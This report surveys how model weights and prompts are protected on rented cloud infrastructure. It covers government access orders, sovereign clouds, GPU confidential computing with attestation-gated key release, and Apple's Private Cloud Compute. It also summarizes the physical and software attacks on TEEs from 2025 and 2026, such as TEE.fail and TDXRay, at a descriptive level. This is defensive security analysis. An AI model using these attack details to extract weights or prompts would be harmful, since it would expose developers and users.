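A provider that holds a customer's encryption key can give the government access to the customer's data, as a case from Guam shows. BitLocker, Microsoft's disk encryption software, is on by default on many Windows computers. A user who is locked out can open the disk with a recovery key, and some users store a copy with Microsoft. In early 2025, the FBI served a warrant on Microsoft for the recovery keys to three encrypted laptops from an investigation into pandemic unemployment fraud, and Microsoft provided the keys, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Gave BitLocker Encryption Keys To The FBI, Report Claims*. *Forbes* broke the story, and Gizmodo's *Microsoft Reportedly Turned Over BitLocker Encryption Keys to the FBI* describes it as the first known case of its kind.

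Microsoft says it gets about 20 requests a year for users' encryption keys and often can't help, because the user never stored the key with the company. The encryption is the same either way, but an order can only get the key from Microsoft if Microsoft has it.

De Bilbao told the National Assembly that Microsoft does not hand over its customers' encryption keys. This is hard to reconcile with the Guam case, which had become public four months earlier, unless she meant only business cloud customers.

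In Guam, the FBI already had the encrypted disks and needed only the keys, whereas a cloud provider usually has both. If the French developer in the earlier example had relied on AWS's default encryption, AWS could retrieve the weights in readable form. A key that the developer manages inside AWS's key service would help only if the developer disabled it in time, which a secrecy order makes unlikely. With an external key, AWS could decrypt the weights only if the developer's own system allowed it. If the developer had encrypted the file before uploading it, AWS could produce only ciphertext.

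David claimed more broadly that the law requires a company to provide only data it can technically access, and that the Nitro servers prevent AWS from accessing customers' data. But Nitro doesn't cover the storage service, which an order for weights would probably target first.

According to Richard, France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, considers encryption insufficient protection against foreign law, notably because customers usually keep the keys in the cloud too. That is a good objection to the usual arrangement, but it is much weaker when the keys are held elsewhere. De Bilbao listed customer-held keys and confidential computing among the situations in which Microsoft could not comply with an order. An external key doesn't protect a running model, but collecting the weights from memory would take more than an ordinary file request, and AWS says it has no tool for doing so.

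### Ordering a provider to change its software

A government might respond by ordering the provider to build the tool, for example as a hypervisor update that reads a running machine's memory.

American law clearly requires a provider to hand over data it controls once its legal challenges fail. Courts can also require reasonable technical help under the All Writs Act of 1789, but it is unsettled whether they can make a company write software to defeat its own security. In February 2016, a judge in California ordered Apple to write software that would let the FBI make unlimited guesses at the passcode of a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple objected, and the FBI withdrew its request before a higher court could rule because it had found another way into the phone. A judge in New York refused a similar request in a drug case that same month, and neither decision binds other courts.

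Intelligence directives might go further. Under Section 702, the government can demand "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary" for the collection, and no public ruling has established whether this includes writing new software. Reuters reported in 2016 that Yahoo had secretly built a program to search its users' incoming email for American intelligence. Yahoo called the report misleading. If the report was right, a provider has already written such software in secret, though for email it could already read.

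Britain has a more explicit power under the Investigatory Powers Act of 2016. The government can issue a technical capability notice, which may require a company to maintain the ability to remove encryption that the company itself applied. The company is not allowed to reveal that it has received one. In February 2025, after press reports of such a notice, Apple stopped offering its strongest cloud encryption to new users in Britain. Apple could withdraw a single feature, but a cloud provider whose whole server design keeps operators out would find it much harder to withdraw that protection.

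The technical barriers that de Bilbao and David relied on are therefore strongest against an order for existing data. An order to change the software would be slower and easier to contest, and more people inside the company would have to know about it. A government would be unlikely to seek such an order in a routine fraud case, but it might if it badly wanted a frontier model.

### Other governments

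Providers from other countries are also under such obligations. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens and companies to support the work of the intelligence services, and Richard notes that another article of the law covers intelligence work abroad. India's data protection law of 2023 lets the state obtain personal data in some circumstances without telling the people concerned.

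The EU's e-evidence regulation, adopted in 2023, lets an authority in one member state order a cloud provider directly to produce or preserve evidence in criminal cases, wherever the data is. De Bilbao cited this as a sign that democracies are converging. The regulation is comparable to the CLOUD Act, which also concerns criminal evidence, but not to Section 702.

### European sovereign clouds

A sovereign cloud is meant to keep data under the control of one country or region. The companies at the National Assembly hearing offered two different versions. Amazon owns its European Sovereign Cloud and staffs it with EU residents. AWS describes it as physically and operationally separate, with no operational control from outside Europe. An American court might still find that the parent company controls what its European subsidiary holds. The staff could refuse an order from headquarters, but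 nobody knows how a court would then treat Amazon.

In the other version, a European company runs American software. Thales, a French defense company, controls a cloud called S3NS that uses Google's technology. According to Geraud de Lescazes, Google has an observer's seat there but no vote or veto. If a court ordered Google to produce a file from S3NS, Google could plausibly answer that it neither had nor controlled the file. Orange and Capgemini run a similar service, Bleu, with Microsoft's technology.

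S3NS received ANSSI's SecNumCloud label in December 2025. France requires the label for the state's most sensitive data, partly to guarantee protection from non-European laws. Geraud de Lescazes acknowledged that Google could not qualify on its own because it is American.

The Senate inquiry rejected even this version, writing that Bleu was not a viable solution because France would still depend on foreign technology that American suppliers could cut off. Losing access is a different danger from disclosure, and local staff and local keys do little to prevent it. AWS's withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, after Anthropic cited an American export-control directive, showed how quickly customers can lose a service. A supplier could also change the software through updates, though Thales or Orange would at least have a chance to inspect them first.

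SecNumCloud services cost 25% to 40% more than the same provider's ordinary ones, according to figures from France's national audit office that Richard cites. The competition authority fears that the cost of earning the label could shut out young European companies, leaving customers with fewer alternatives to American providers. The Senate's law committee therefore narrowed a bill on public cloud contracts to sensitive data, exempted small towns and delayed its start until 2030. The Senate passed its version on December 17, 2025 (Sénat, *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques*, 2025), and a National Assembly committee has since adopted an amended version. France also wanted an EU-wide security label to require protection from foreign law, but that requirement was removed from the drafts in April 2024.

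A French developer worried mainly about American warrants would get better legal protection from a cloud that a European company really controls than from an American company's European subsidiary. Encrypting archived weights before upload would cost less and work on any cloud. An American developer would gain much less by moving its weights to S3NS, because a US court could order the developer itself to retrieve them.

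## Confidential computing for model weights on rented GPUs

A server must decrypt a model's weights to run it, and on an ordinary host, anyone who controls the hypervisor can then read them from memory. Confidential computing relies on the processor and the GPU to block this access. The weights are decrypted only inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), which isolates a program's memory from the host's owner and can prove to a remote developer which software it has loaded.

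A trusted execution environment (TEE) protects weights well against an administrator who works remotely, but much less against someone who can open the server. In 2025, researchers broke the protection on current Intel and AMD servers with equipment costing less than $1,000.

### Who drops out and who remains

In a trusted execution environment (TEE), the processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key that it never gives to the hypervisor. The hypervisor can still start and stop the machine, but if it reads the memory, it gets ciphertext. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that the hardware turns off debugging features such as breakpoints, which would otherwise let an outsider watch the program run.

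Intel's older technology, SGX, protects a single program. Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, so a developer can usually run existing software in one without rewriting it.

The provider's administrators can no longer read the weights, though they can still interrupt the developer's work or delete its files. The developer still has to trust the chip makers, whose keys sign the evidence about what a machine is running. It also has to trust the chips' firmware, and outsiders can inspect little of NVIDIA's GPU firmware. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of NVIDIA's protected mode, calls the system proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. An earlier version of the study, *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), reported that only one component was open source. The researchers could only speculate about parts that their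 experiments did not reach.

Developers of the software inside the TEE, including the operating system, the GPU driver and the AI libraries, can also still expose the weights, because a bug in any of these can leak them however well the processor encrypts its memory. Finally, anyone who can tamper with the hardware may be able to expose the weights.

### A deployment, step by step

Suppose that a developer rents a server with eight GPUs for its one-terabyte model. It has encrypted the weights and stored the ciphertext with the provider, but it keeps the key in its own key service somewhere else. The server would start roughly like this:

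1. The provider starts a protected virtual machine. The processor encrypts the machine's memory and records a measurement, a cryptographic fingerprint of the software it loads.
2. The GPUs start in their protected mode. They block the rest of the server from reading the protected part of their memory, and they turn off features that could reveal its contents.
3. The virtual machine and each GPU agree on keys for an encrypted channel. From then on, everything that crosses the PCIe link between them is ciphertext, so a technician who taps the link learns nothing useful.
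4. The processor signs a statement containing the measurement, and each GPU signs a report about its own state. A verifier checks that the signatures lead back to Intel or AMD and to NVIDIA. Intel offers a service that checks its own processor's statement, forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA and returns both results together.
5. The virtual machine sends this evidence to the developer's key service, along with a temporary public key. If the chips are genuine and the measurement matches software that the developer has approved, the key service encrypts the data key with the temporary public key and sends it back. Only that virtual machine can open it.
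6. The virtual machine fetches the encrypted weights from storage, decrypts them in its protected memory and sends them through the encrypted channels to the GPUs.

The provider's network and storage carry everything in this exchange only as ciphertext. If an administrator adds a few lines of spying code to the software, the measurement changes and the key service does not release the key.

Confidential computing closes a gap in Google's external keys, where the customer's key manager has to release the data key to Google's storage service. It also differs from the attestation in Amazon's Mantle because the company that signs the evidence does not run the server.

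Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider the cloud provider's key service the most convenient place for the key, but using it makes the provider a trusted party again. A developer can avoid this by running a separate key service, but must then build it securely and check attestation correctly. A third option is to run the key service inside a TEE, so that the key never exists anywhere else. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights.

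They recommend that the software inside the TEE be a general-purpose loader that contains no secrets, because anyone can unpack and inspect its image. The same loader can then serve many models. It also needs few updates, so the developer has fewer measurements to approve.

### Protecting weights and protecting prompts

Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the confidentiality of weights and of prompts as separate goals, and a system can achieve one without the other. In the deployment above, for example, if a customer's encrypted connection ended at one of the provider's ordinary servers, which then passed the prompt on to the TEE, the provider could read every prompt but have no access to the weights.

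To protect the prompts as well, the customer's own software has to check the attestation and encrypt each prompt so that only the TEE can open it. Even then, the customer knows only the fingerprint of the software that receives the prompt, and that software could save a copy or send it to the developer. The customer therefore needs to see the source code and confirm that the running program was built from it.

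If the developer builds the program alone, the customer and the provider cannot be sure it matches its source code, and the developer has the same problem if the provider builds it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic prefer a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source code gets an identical file and can compare its fingerprint with the one in the attestation. Public logs of approved software can also help.

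The developer is the one that needs assurance that its weights are protected, and it usually writes the software itself. This makes weights easier than prompts to protect without anyone else's cooperation. Protecting prompts can also interfere with monitoring for misuse, which Anthropic required for Claude Fable 5. A developer could run automated monitoring inside the TEE, but sending flagged conversations to human reviewers would expose prompts outside it.

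Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a stricter goal for models with dangerous capabilities: keeping the weights from the developer's own staff. A developer could train the model inside a TEE, so that no readable copy existed outside one. If the developer trains it elsewhere, they have to destroy the readable copy after encrypting the model, or a thief could take that copy.

### Ways around a working TEE

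Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume an attacker who controls every machine and network outside the trusted execution environment, which is roughly the position of a cloud provider. In many of their scenarios, the attacker exploits the developer's mistakes without breaking the chip's encryption.

Suppose that version 1 of the loader has a bug that lets an attacker run code inside it. The developer releases version 2 but forgets to tell the key service to reject version 1. An attacker at the provider can start version 1, which correctly attests that it is version 1 and receives the key, and then use the bug to copy the weights out. The developer can prevent this by withdrawing a version's access to the key as soon as that version is retired.

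A careless developer might let the key service accept a TEE running in debug mode, which lets outsiders monitor the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also warn about the systems that build the loader. If an attacker inserts malicious code before the developer records the loader's measurement, the developer will approve the malicious version as genuine.

The host also carries every message to and from the TEE, so its administrators can alter or replace any message that the software doesn't check properly. For instance, if the loader fails to verify the key service's identity, an attacker could impersonate the service.

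An attacker might copy the encrypted weights and wait for a way to decrypt them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that this could become possible years later if the key service is compromised or there is a breakthrough in codebreaking. By then, the stolen model would probably be far behind the newest ones.

### What it costs

The best public measurements on recent hardware come from Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They tested a server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs with and without confidential computing, keeping everything else the same. They work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from low overhead figures, but they also published the unfavorable ones.

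Wang, Waqas and Smith, who work for Mozilla's subsidiary Anonym, tested NVIDIA's older H100 on Google Cloud in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026). They report that the unprotected server produced 17.7% more text with one model and 21.1% more with another, so protection reduced output by about 15% and 17%. With protection on, the first word of an answer also took 22% to 28% longer to arrive.

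| Hardware | Work | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|
| One H100, on Google Cloud | Two fairly small models | About 15% and 17% less output |
| One B200, standard software | A small model | 34% to 39% less output |
| One B200, adapted software | A model with 72 billion weights | Typically about 1% or less |
| Four B200s, adapted software | A model with 229 billion weights | About 1.5% less output |
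| Eight B200s, adapted software | The same model | About 3% less output, but 14% for short answers |
| Eight B200s | Training | 10% to 13% slower |

The large differences arise because protection mostly slows communication between the main processor and the GPU, and hardly slows the GPU's arithmetic. Each command from the main processor to a GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer under protection. In one test, the serving software sent about 185 commands for each step of generating text. The delays added 2.2 milliseconds to a step that took 4.5 milliseconds without protection, making it about 50% longer. Software that bundles many commands avoids most of this delay. Other changes let the GPU keep working while results travel back to the main processor.

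Encrypting the traffic between GPUs adds overhead that software can't remove. This traffic is heaviest while the GPUs process the prompt, so the relative overhead is greater when the answer is short.

Other results fit this explanation. *EnclaveX* (2026) found that protection reduces the H200's performance a lot when the GPU handles short inputs in small batches, and less as inputs and batches grow. NVIDIA advertises 98% of unprotected performance in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. Asad and Grunseid's results show that suitable workloads can reach that figure.

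A developer that needs 1,000 GPUs without protection would have to rent about 31 more to make up for a 3% performance loss, or about 176 more for a 15% loss. Large developers can afford to adapt their software and should be able to keep the loss near 3%. Wang and colleagues advise others with a similar single-GPU setup to start by reserving 15% to 25% extra capacity.

Loading the weights into a protected GPU is also slower. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.5 gigabytes per second in one test, compared with 51.6 without protection. If eight GPUs each loaded an eighth of a one-terabyte model at those speeds, they would need 36 seconds instead of about two and a half. That delay is minor for a server that then runs for weeks. The protected mode also disables the usual tools for measuring what a GPU is doing, because they could leak data, and engineers may mind that more.

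### Large models on many GPUs

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model needs at least 13 of them for its weights alone. The Google Cloud machine that Wang and colleagues tested has one H100. Protecting a frontier model therefore requires extending the TEE across many GPUs and the links between them.

On the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, NVIDIA does this by assigning all eight GPUs in a server, and the four switches that connect them, to a single virtual machine. This is the only arrangement the mode supports, according to NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes*. The mode leaves the links between the GPUs unencrypted, according to an answer on NVIDIA's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* The hypervisor can't read the traffic on those links, but someone with physical access might be able to.

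The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts the links. Asad and Grunseid's eight B200s had 183 gigabytes of usable memory each, or about 1.46 terabytes in total, so one protected server could hold the whole model.

NVIDIA's newest generation, Rubin, extends protection to an entire rack. VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that the system has entered production and lists Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave and nine other cloud companies as adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing. AWS and Google are not on the list, but it may be incomplete, and Google already offers the protected H100. In *Confidential AI Solutions*, NVIDIA also promotes "Confidential Bare Metal" to developers of frontier models.

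Work that spans several servers is harder to protect. GPUs in different servers normally exchange data directly over the network, but Asad and Grunseid found that the protected mode on Blackwell blocks this, so the data has to take a slower route through the main processors. This could be a serious handicap for training frontier models, which takes thousands of GPUs. A newer standard for connecting devices to protected virtual machines should make the slower route unnecessary, but in June 2026 the system they tested did not yet have the required hardware and driver support.

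*Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates a chance of about 70% that OpenAI and Anthropic will both launch services built on confidential computing by mid-2027. It argues that stealing model weights from such a service would require breaking the same protections that keep users' prompts private.

### Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium

Google and Amazon also rent out AI chips they designed themselves, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Neither company appears to have announced a customer feature for these chips that matches NVIDIA's, which encrypts the channel to the main processor and provides a signed report that a developer's key service can check.

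Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a fallback for AI processors without confidential computing features. The developer protects the virtual machine on the main processor, and the host's hardware or hypervisor ensures that only this virtual machine can use the AI processor. They call the approach "not airtight", partly because the weights cross the link between the two processors unencrypted.

A Trainium server resembles this fallback. It runs on Nitro, whose hypervisor assigns devices to one virtual machine, and operators cannot log in to it. The developer can use Nitro's attestation to check the software in that machine. A developer on TPUs can rely on Google's internal rules and the log of staff access. In both cases the developer still has to trust the provider.

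Adding NVIDIA's features to these chips would only partly change that, because anyone who uses a TEE has to trust the chip maker, which here is also the provider. A signed report from a TPU could still stop an ordinary Google administrator from loading altered software, but it would offer much less protection against someone with access to Google's signing keys or the chip's firmware.

### The physical attacks of 2025

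In the fall of 2025, two groups of researchers showed three ways to defeat TEEs by placing a small device called an interposer between a server's memory and its motherboard.

In the first attack, Battering RAM, researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham used a device costing less than 50 euros to extract sensitive information from servers protected by Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap, which breaks SGX by monitoring traffic between the processor and memory, according to Kaspersky's *Hacking TEEs in server infrastructure*. Keysight's *DRAM Interposer Attacks on Confidential Computing* (2025) put the cost of the devices in these two projects at $50 to $1,000.

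Both attacks used DDR4, an older type of memory, so newer servers seemed safe at first. On October 28, 2025, the WireTap team announced TEE.fail, which works on the newer DDR5 and broke SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) write in *TEE.fail* that hobbyists could build the equipment from secondhand parts for under $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000.

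| Attack | Hardware affected | Equipment | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon processors and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 | Under 50 euros | Data in protected memory |
| WireTap | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon processors, with DDR4 | Up to about $1,000 | Data in protected memory |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6, and AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5, with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys inside an AMD virtual machine |

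All three attacks work because the processors always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext, which lets an eavesdropper look for patterns. Intel's earlier version of SGX for personal computers avoided this weakness, but it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. Intel gave up that safeguard to protect up to a terabyte on servers.

The stolen attestation keys are the most serious result for model weights. Using a key from a processor that Intel's system still rated fully up to date, the researchers could falsely attest that an unprotected machine was a genuine TEE. A developer's key service that accepted the attestation would send the data key to a machine whose owner could read everything on it.

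The researchers also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running unprotected workloads, including software for using a language model. They presented a genuine attestation from a GPU in another computer as their own, so they did not have to break a GPU. This is possible because the processor and the GPU produce separate evidence, and nothing reliably links the two once the processor's evidence is false.

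### How the chip makers replied

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the company still considers physical attacks of this type out of scope despite the new research. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and adds that AMD does not plan to provide mitigations. SecurityWeek had already observed that neither company seemed concerned about Battering RAM.

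Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that it could not fix the memory encryption in existing processors with an update. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for coping with the attacks, concludes that waiting for a hardware fix is not realistic. It notes that Intel has discontinued the version of SGX that resisted such attacks, partly for performance reasons.

The companies had already said that their products do not fully stop physical attacks, so they broke no explicit promise. But according to Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), all three chip makers emphasize how well TEEs protect servers in remote locations, where physical access is a top threat. HD Moore, who runs the security company runZero, says there that "it's hard for a customer to know what they are getting" from confidential computing in the cloud.

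### Newer attacks that need only software

*TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh et al., 2026) shows that an administrator who controls the host can reconstruct the prompts that users send to a language model inside a virtual machine protected by TDX. The attack requires no physical access to the hardware, and it worked on all three generations of Intel processors tested, including the recent Xeon 6.

TDXRay recovers the words in a prompt without decrypting anything. Before a model processes a prompt, software on the main processor looks up each word or part of a word in a table. The host can observe which parts of memory the software uses, and this reveals the words. Protecting the GPU doesn't help, because the lookup happens before the GPU receives the prompt.

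This method reveals much less about weights, because a model normally reads them in an order that doesn't depend on their values. The attack illustrates why the protection of weights and the protection of prompts need to be assessed separately.

Hornetz and colleagues notified Intel, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies in November 2025. Intel does not intend TDX to stop this type of leak, but developers can defend against it. The researchers wrote a replacement for the lookup table that behaves the same way whatever the prompt contains, and found the loss of speed acceptable.

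Another software attack targets attestation. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, cites a 2026 paper in which researchers extracted a secret from EPYC Milan, an older AMD server processor, without special equipment. The processor uses this secret to derive the keys that sign its attestation. A developer can reduce the risk by having its key service reject Milan processors.

### When the provider owns the building

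Intel and AMD leave physical security to whoever runs the data center. This makes sense for a bank that keeps servers in its own building. But a cloud customer may be buying confidential computing to avoid having to trust the provider, which employs the technicians and guards. Excluding physical attacks then leaves the customer unprotected against some of the people it was worried about. KU Leuven names data center maintenance staff as possible attackers, along with large-scale government surveillance, and says the attack leaves no trace.

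Confidential computing still makes theft considerably harder. According to a news report quoted in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025), TEE.fail requires control of the host's operating system as well as access to its memory slots. In a large cloud, different staff usually have these two kinds of access. A technician can open the server but has no administrative rights on it, while an administrator may work on another continent. Either would need an accomplice or stolen credentials, whereas a single administrator could steal the weights from an ordinary host.

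*TEE Anchor* argues that machines in well-guarded data centers are more resistant to these attacks. That is true for outsiders, but a thief doesn't have to attack the server that runs the model. If the developer's key service accepts any genuine Intel processor, the thief could satisfy its check with a key extracted from a processor in a garage. The thief would also need the encrypted weights, which an insider on the provider's storage team might be able to copy.

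Chuang and colleagues suggest two defenses. The developer can have its key service accept only specific processors known to be in secure places, or require proof that the processor is in a trusted cloud's data center. Both defenses stop a thief working from a garage, but they don't help much against the provider's own technicians, who work in the building where the approved processors are kept.

The provider itself can overcome the separation between jobs by instructing a technician and an administrator to work together. Microsoft told French legislators that confidential computing was one of the situations in which it could not comply with an order for data. On present hardware, that claim is better read as applying only to its ordinary tools. A government could in theory order a provider to physically attack its own servers, though the provider would have strong grounds to resist. No public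 evidence suggests that anyone has used such attacks to steal a model from a commercial cloud.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, as saying that confidential computing should make an attack by a platform's owner no longer "economically or logically viable". Equipment costing $1,000 is no economic obstacle to stealing frontier weights, so the main obstacles are getting two kinds of access at once and the risk of getting caught.

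RAND sets a stricter standard for the most dangerous models. To withstand state-sponsored thieves, it recommends keeping weights in a TEE that includes protection against physical attacks, with audited software and an encryption key that never leaves the TEE. The Intel and AMD processors in today's servers don't meet the physical requirement by themselves. A developer could try to make up the difference by negotiating for a locked cage, tamper-evident seals and its own guards, or by putting the servers in a building it controls. These measures cost more and make renting less convenient, but they address the physical attacks that the chip makers have left out of scope.

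## Checking the provider's claims from outside: Apple's Private Cloud Compute

In 2024, Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC), a set of servers for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac to handle alone. For example, a server has to read a user's emails to summarize them. Apple wanted outsiders to be able to check that its own staff could not read them.

PCC protects prompts rather than model weights, and Apple designed it for its own users, not for companies renting servers. But it is a good test of how much an outsider can verify, because Apple publishes the software its PCC servers run. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* notes that ordinary cloud services do not give researchers their full production software.

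### What Apple promises

Apple set five requirements for the system:

- **Stateless computation:** servers use a request only to answer it and keep nothing afterward.
- **Enforceable guarantees:** technical limits, not staff policies, protect the data.
- **No privileged runtime access:** Apple's engineers have no way around the protections, even during an outage.
- **Non-targetability:** an attacker can't go after one chosen user without attacking the whole system.
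- **Verifiable transparency:** researchers can check these promises, and can check that the software they inspected is what the servers run.

To remove privileged access, Apple left remote shells and interactive debugging tools off the servers. The servers have no general-purpose log, and only log entries and measurements that Apple has specified in advance can leave them. Amazon's Mantle also omits login tools, but its customers have to trust AWS on this, whereas researchers can download PCC's software and check for such tools themselves.

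Non-targetability is meant to limit an attacker who has compromised a few servers, perhaps by opening them up. Intel and AMD exclude such physical attacks from what their processors protect against, but Apple includes them. Requests first pass through a relay run by another company, which hides the user's internet address from Apple. The device proves its right to use the service with a token that doesn't identify the user. The load balancer, which suggests servers for each request, therefore can't steer a particular person's requests to a compromised server.

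Each device also encrypts its request to only a few servers. If one server in 10,000 were compromised and each request were encrypted to 10 servers chosen at random, the attacker could decrypt about one request in 1,000. Most of these would come from people the attacker doesn't know, though a request's contents might still reveal who sent it.

### What a device checks before it sends anything

When someone asks an iPhone to summarize a long email, the phone goes through roughly these steps:

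1. It asks for servers and receives a short list, with an attestation from each one. The attestation contains the server's public key and the measurement, or fingerprint, of its software.
2. It checks that Apple has issued a certificate for that server's hardware.
3. It compares the measurement with a public log of PCC software releases, and rejects any server whose software is not there.
4. It encrypts the request so that only the servers that passed can open it. The load balancer and the relay handle only ciphertext.

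Phones would therefore not send anything to a server whose software an Apple engineer had secretly altered. Apple could add the altered version to the log, but that would leave permanent evidence of it there.

### How a public log works

An append-only log is a list that its operator can add to but can't change or shorten without detection. It relies on hashes, short fingerprints that change completely if the data changes at all.

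A Merkle tree is a tree of hashes that ends in a single hash, called the root, which depends on every entry in a log. For a log with 1,048,576 entries, the operator hashes each entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 524,288 hashes. The 20th round of pairing produces the root.

The operator can prove that an entry is in a log of about a million entries by sending 20 hashes. The first is the hash that was paired with the entry's own hash, the second is the one that was paired with the result, and so on up the tree. Starting with the entry's hash, the phone combines them in order and checks that it ends up with the root. With typical 32-byte hashes, the proof takes 640 bytes, and doubling the log adds one more hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find false hashes that lead to the same root.

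A similar proof shows that a newer version of the log contains all of an older version, unchanged. For this comparison, someone must have saved the older root, so it helps if many people watch the log.

A dishonest operator could keep two logs, showing an honest one to researchers and another to its victims. Each log would pass the tests above, so people could detect this only by comparing the logs' roots. Apple forbids such conflicting views in the website certificate logs it accepts from other companies, but it runs the PCC log itself, so users depend on researchers or other devices seeing the same log as they do.

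The log also can't show that a release is harmless. Apple promises to publish each release's software within 90 days of adding it to the log, or sooner if the relevant software updates come out. In principle, phones could send data for weeks to software that no outsider has had a chance to inspect.

### What researchers have found

Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes a research environment that runs the PCC software on an ordinary Mac. Researchers can download each release, check the log's consistency, send requests to demonstration models and modify the software to see how it behaves. Apple also publishes the source code of some important parts, including those that check attestations and filter logs. It offers up to $1 million for reports of the most serious flaws.

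Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports a flaw, found through the research environment, that compromised PCC's privacy guarantees. The finding earned a $150,000 reward, and Apple has since fixed the flaw.

Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, examined the software on users' devices instead. They confirmed that iPhones and Macs use the published protocol, but found that Apple's servers didn't always behave as documented. The servers accepted some "one-time" tokens between two and five times. They also didn't check that two related tokens belonged together, although Apple's documentation said they did, and they skipped a signature check that appears in the published source code.

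None of this exposed anyone's emails, but a researcher who had read only the source code would have believed that the servers were checking the signature. Apple thanked Dittmar and colleagues and clarified its documentation, but did not change the protocol or the checks.

Researchers have trouble finding such differences because PCC lacks reproducible builds. Apple has also released only part of the source code, so researchers have to work out what the rest does from its machine instructions. This is slow, and they could miss a well-hidden flaw.

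### What still rests on trust in Apple

The phone trusts a server's attestation because Apple has certified the key inside the server's chip. If Apple certified a fake server that copied a measurement from the log, the phone could not detect it. The check therefore depends on how Apple builds its servers and issues certificates.

Apple takes high-resolution images of the components at the factory, seals each server and activates a switch that detects tampering. Several teams examine the servers again at the data center, with an observer from outside the company. According to EY (2026), the accounting firm that audited this process, issuing a certificate requires people from three separate Apple teams. Each server must pass five checks, and the teams also confirm that the signing hardware has not issued any certificates in between.

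These measures make it very hard for a single employee or a small group to slip in a fake server. They offer much less protection if Apple itself decides to cheat, since it employs all three teams. Apple also writes the phone software that performs the check and could release a version that skips it. Researchers can examine that software too and might notice the change, but perhaps not before the phones had sent some data.

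### Running on Google's machines

In June 2026, Apple began extending PCC to Google Cloud, using Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. This put Apple in the same position as other AI developers, whose software runs on machines that another company's staff maintain.

*Expanding Private Cloud Compute* states that Apple still controls which software the servers may run and will publish all of it. Apple also keeps an append-only record of every Google machine in the system. This record could help against the physical attacks of 2025, in which researchers extracted keys from Intel processors, because an attacker's own machine would not be listed. For any component that could leak user data, Apple requires attestation based on hardware from at least two independent companies, so stealing one company's keys should not be enough to fake it.

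Involving more companies also creates more possible points of failure. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) notes that users now have to trust a larger set of vendors, firmware and supply chains. The second company's signature makes it harder to fake a server, but it doesn't stop a bug in the first company's firmware from leaking data from a real one.

It is unclear how complete the protections are. Apple said in June that it would phase them in during a summer preview, and it does not appear to have announced that it has finished. In July, Christoffel (2026) reported in *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google* that Apple had started asking users before sending their data to Google Cloud.

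PCC is also becoming more complicated. Apple's current security guide, whose contents page ConductAtlas recorded, covers an agent that holds conversations, uses tools and keeps limited information between requests. This can be consistent with Apple's promise to delete data, but it gives researchers more to check than a server that answers a single request and keeps nothing.

Apple's announcement is about user data and includes no comparable promise that outsiders can check how well the models' weights are protected from Google's staff.

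### Google's and Meta's versions

Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025 to run its Gemini models on requests from phones. The main difference from Apple's system is that the phone relies on Google to check the servers. The phone encrypts its request to a key that Google's internal key service holds. The key service decrypts the request only for a server with a permit from Borg Prime, the program that manages Google's servers. Borg Prime checks the server's attestation before issuing the permit.

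Google hired NCC Group, which had also reviewed Amazon's Nitro design, to spend 100 person-days examining the system. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* that users get strong protection from malicious insiders, and that outsiders should not get the data "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so". They considered this exception unavoidable because the maker of the AI chips can always build in a way to extract data.

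The reviewers had to take a good deal on trust. Google told them that only three programs handle users' raw data, and they couldn't feasibly check all the others. They watched over a shared screen as Google's staff crashed the programs to show that a crash would not save private data to disk. The review did not cover the AMD processor platform that isolates much of the system.

Google publishes a fingerprint of each program before using it, but if outsiders cannot obtain the program, the fingerprint shows them only whether it has changed. Google called the outside review a first step and promised to let experts inspect the attestations and more of the software later. It does not appear to have announced that they can do so yet.

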